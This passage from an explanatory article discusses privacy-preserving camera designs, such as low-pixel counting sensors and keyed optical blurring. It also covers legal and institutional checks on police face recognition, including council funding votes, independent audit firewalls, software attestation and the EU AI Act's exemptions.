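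To test privacy, Klotz and Nayar tried to recognise 100 people from simulated measurements by 16 pixels designed for counting. The system was right 2 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing. This is weak evidence of protection against a determined abuser, who would design the masks for faces and use many more pixels. Klotz and Nayar don't claim to guarantee privacy, and they expect a camera designed for face recognition to need almost as many pixels as an ordinary one.

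The masks in the prototype slide out, so an operator could swap them. Klotz and Nayar also suggest a liquid-crystal version with masks that software could change, which would make repurposing even easier. The system also needs an ordinary camera at the start. The one in the middle of the prototype recorded an hour of video to train the room-monitoring system. A privacy-conscious buyer would have to make sure someone removed it afterwards.

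Conditional imaging keeps the detail but scrambles it. Lian, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing*, place a programmable optical element in the camera that blurs each frame differently before the light reaches the sensor:

y = H(k)x + noise

The scene is x, the recorded picture is y, and H is the effect of the optics. The key, k, is a list of 36 numbers chosen at random for each frame. Someone with the key can calculate the blur and largely undo it. If the blur were always the same, anyone who worked it out once could undo it in every picture. The prototype encrypts the keys and sends them separately, so a landlord, for example, could release only the frames from the minute when a window broke.

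Lian and colleagues measured how well face-recognition software could tell pairs of pictures of the same person from pairs of different people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pictures reconstructed with the key scored 0.91. Without the key, the best attack, trained on 10,304 pairs of blurred and clear pictures, scored 0.67. That score includes only reconstructions in which the software could find a face, but it is above 0.5, so some information about identity still leaks.

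The experiments used photographs of faces shown by a projector, not people in a street. An attacker with video would also have many frames of the same face, each blurred differently, and combining them might reveal more. But a real abuser may not need to attack the system, because a police force that holds the keys can reconstruct every frame and run any recognition model on the result. An operator could also switch off the blurring, as Lian and colleagues did to take their reference pictures. The design protects the people filmed only if someone independent of the operator, such as a court, controls the keys and can check that the blurring is on.

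Both cameras would still protect people from an operator with an excellent recognition model, as long as their limits stayed in place. But a city looking for wanted people won't buy a camera that can't recognise them. These cameras make the most sense where the buyer only needs a count, as in an office or a station. A law could require them there, so that the operator couldn't start recognising people with a software update.

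### Purchases, audits and inspections

A council can stop a surveillance system by refusing to pay for it. More than 20 American cities require elected councillors to approve surveillance technology before the police acquire it. Crow's Nest's news digest *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026) reports that police in Plymouth unplugged their Flock cameras after the council voted to end the contract. Refusing funding works whatever model the cameras run, but it doesn't work against a privately funded network like Project NOLA's.

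Once a council has bought a system, someone has to check how officers use it. *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a proposal by Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan. A city would send everything its camera AI produces through a firewall run by an independent body, the Recorder. Before each release, the operator would declare the cameras, the time range and the purpose. The Recorder, which would never see the content itself, would check the declaration against the legal rules and log its decision in a record that is hard to alter.

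An operator could still lie, for example by claiming to be looking for a missing child while following a journalist. Unannounced audits would compare declarations with what the operator had actually released. Fujii wants the expected penalty to exceed the expected gain:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from misuse

If auditors check one release in 50 and recognise half of the false declarations they see, a false declaration has a 1 per cent chance of being caught. To deter an officer who could sell a record of someone's movements for $2,000, the penalty would then have to be worth more than $200,000. Losing a career might be enough. A fine would deter a government department less, because it only moves public money from one account to another.

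Fujii acknowledges other weaknesses. An operator who bypasses the firewall leaves no record, the Recorder could come under the influence of the people it oversees, and the system would enforce any discriminatory rules it was given. On-device models make the firewall easier to bypass. A central system may have only one network exit to guard, while 1,000 cameras with their own mobile connections have 1,000. An operator can also remove a memory card without using a network.

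Outsiders can also inspect the software, as they did with Meta's app. A public agency buying police cameras could require in the contract that inspectors have access to the software. It could also require remote attestation, in which a secure chip in the camera computes a hash of the software and signs it, so inspectors can confirm that the camera runs the approved version. Attestation would reveal an unapproved update that switched on face recognition, but it wouldn't reveal misuse of approved functions, such as adding a journalist to the watchlist, unless inspectors also checked the list.

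### Security agencies, weak enforcement and authoritarian states

Many surveillance laws exempt the agencies with the greatest powers. The AI Act's *Article 2*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them. *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that this contradicts earlier EU case law, and that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. Because the exemption requires exclusive use, police can't escape the Act by sharing their cameras with an intelligence service. Verfassungsblog adds that EU data-protection law may still apply in some cases. People would have to know about the surveillance to test these limits in court.

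Weak enforcement can also make a strict rule ineffective against ordinary police. In March 2025 Hungary banned Pride marches and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who took part, who would normally be fined. The offence is far too minor to justify live identification under the AI Act, but a government can argue that comparing recorded pictures isn't live. The Act allows fines for prohibited uses of up to €35 million, or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher, but each member state decides how far these apply to its own public authorities.

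In an authoritarian state, the government that runs the cameras also controls the legislature and the courts. Moscow police arrested Nikolay Glukhin in 2019 after he travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester, and they appear to have found him through face recognition. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in July 2023. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe, which the court is part of, and had passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments. Also in July 2023, the EU imposed sanctions on NtechLab, which had supplied face recognition for Moscow's cameras. Sanctions can make it harder for such a company to buy parts and sell abroad, but they can't remove a model the city already has.
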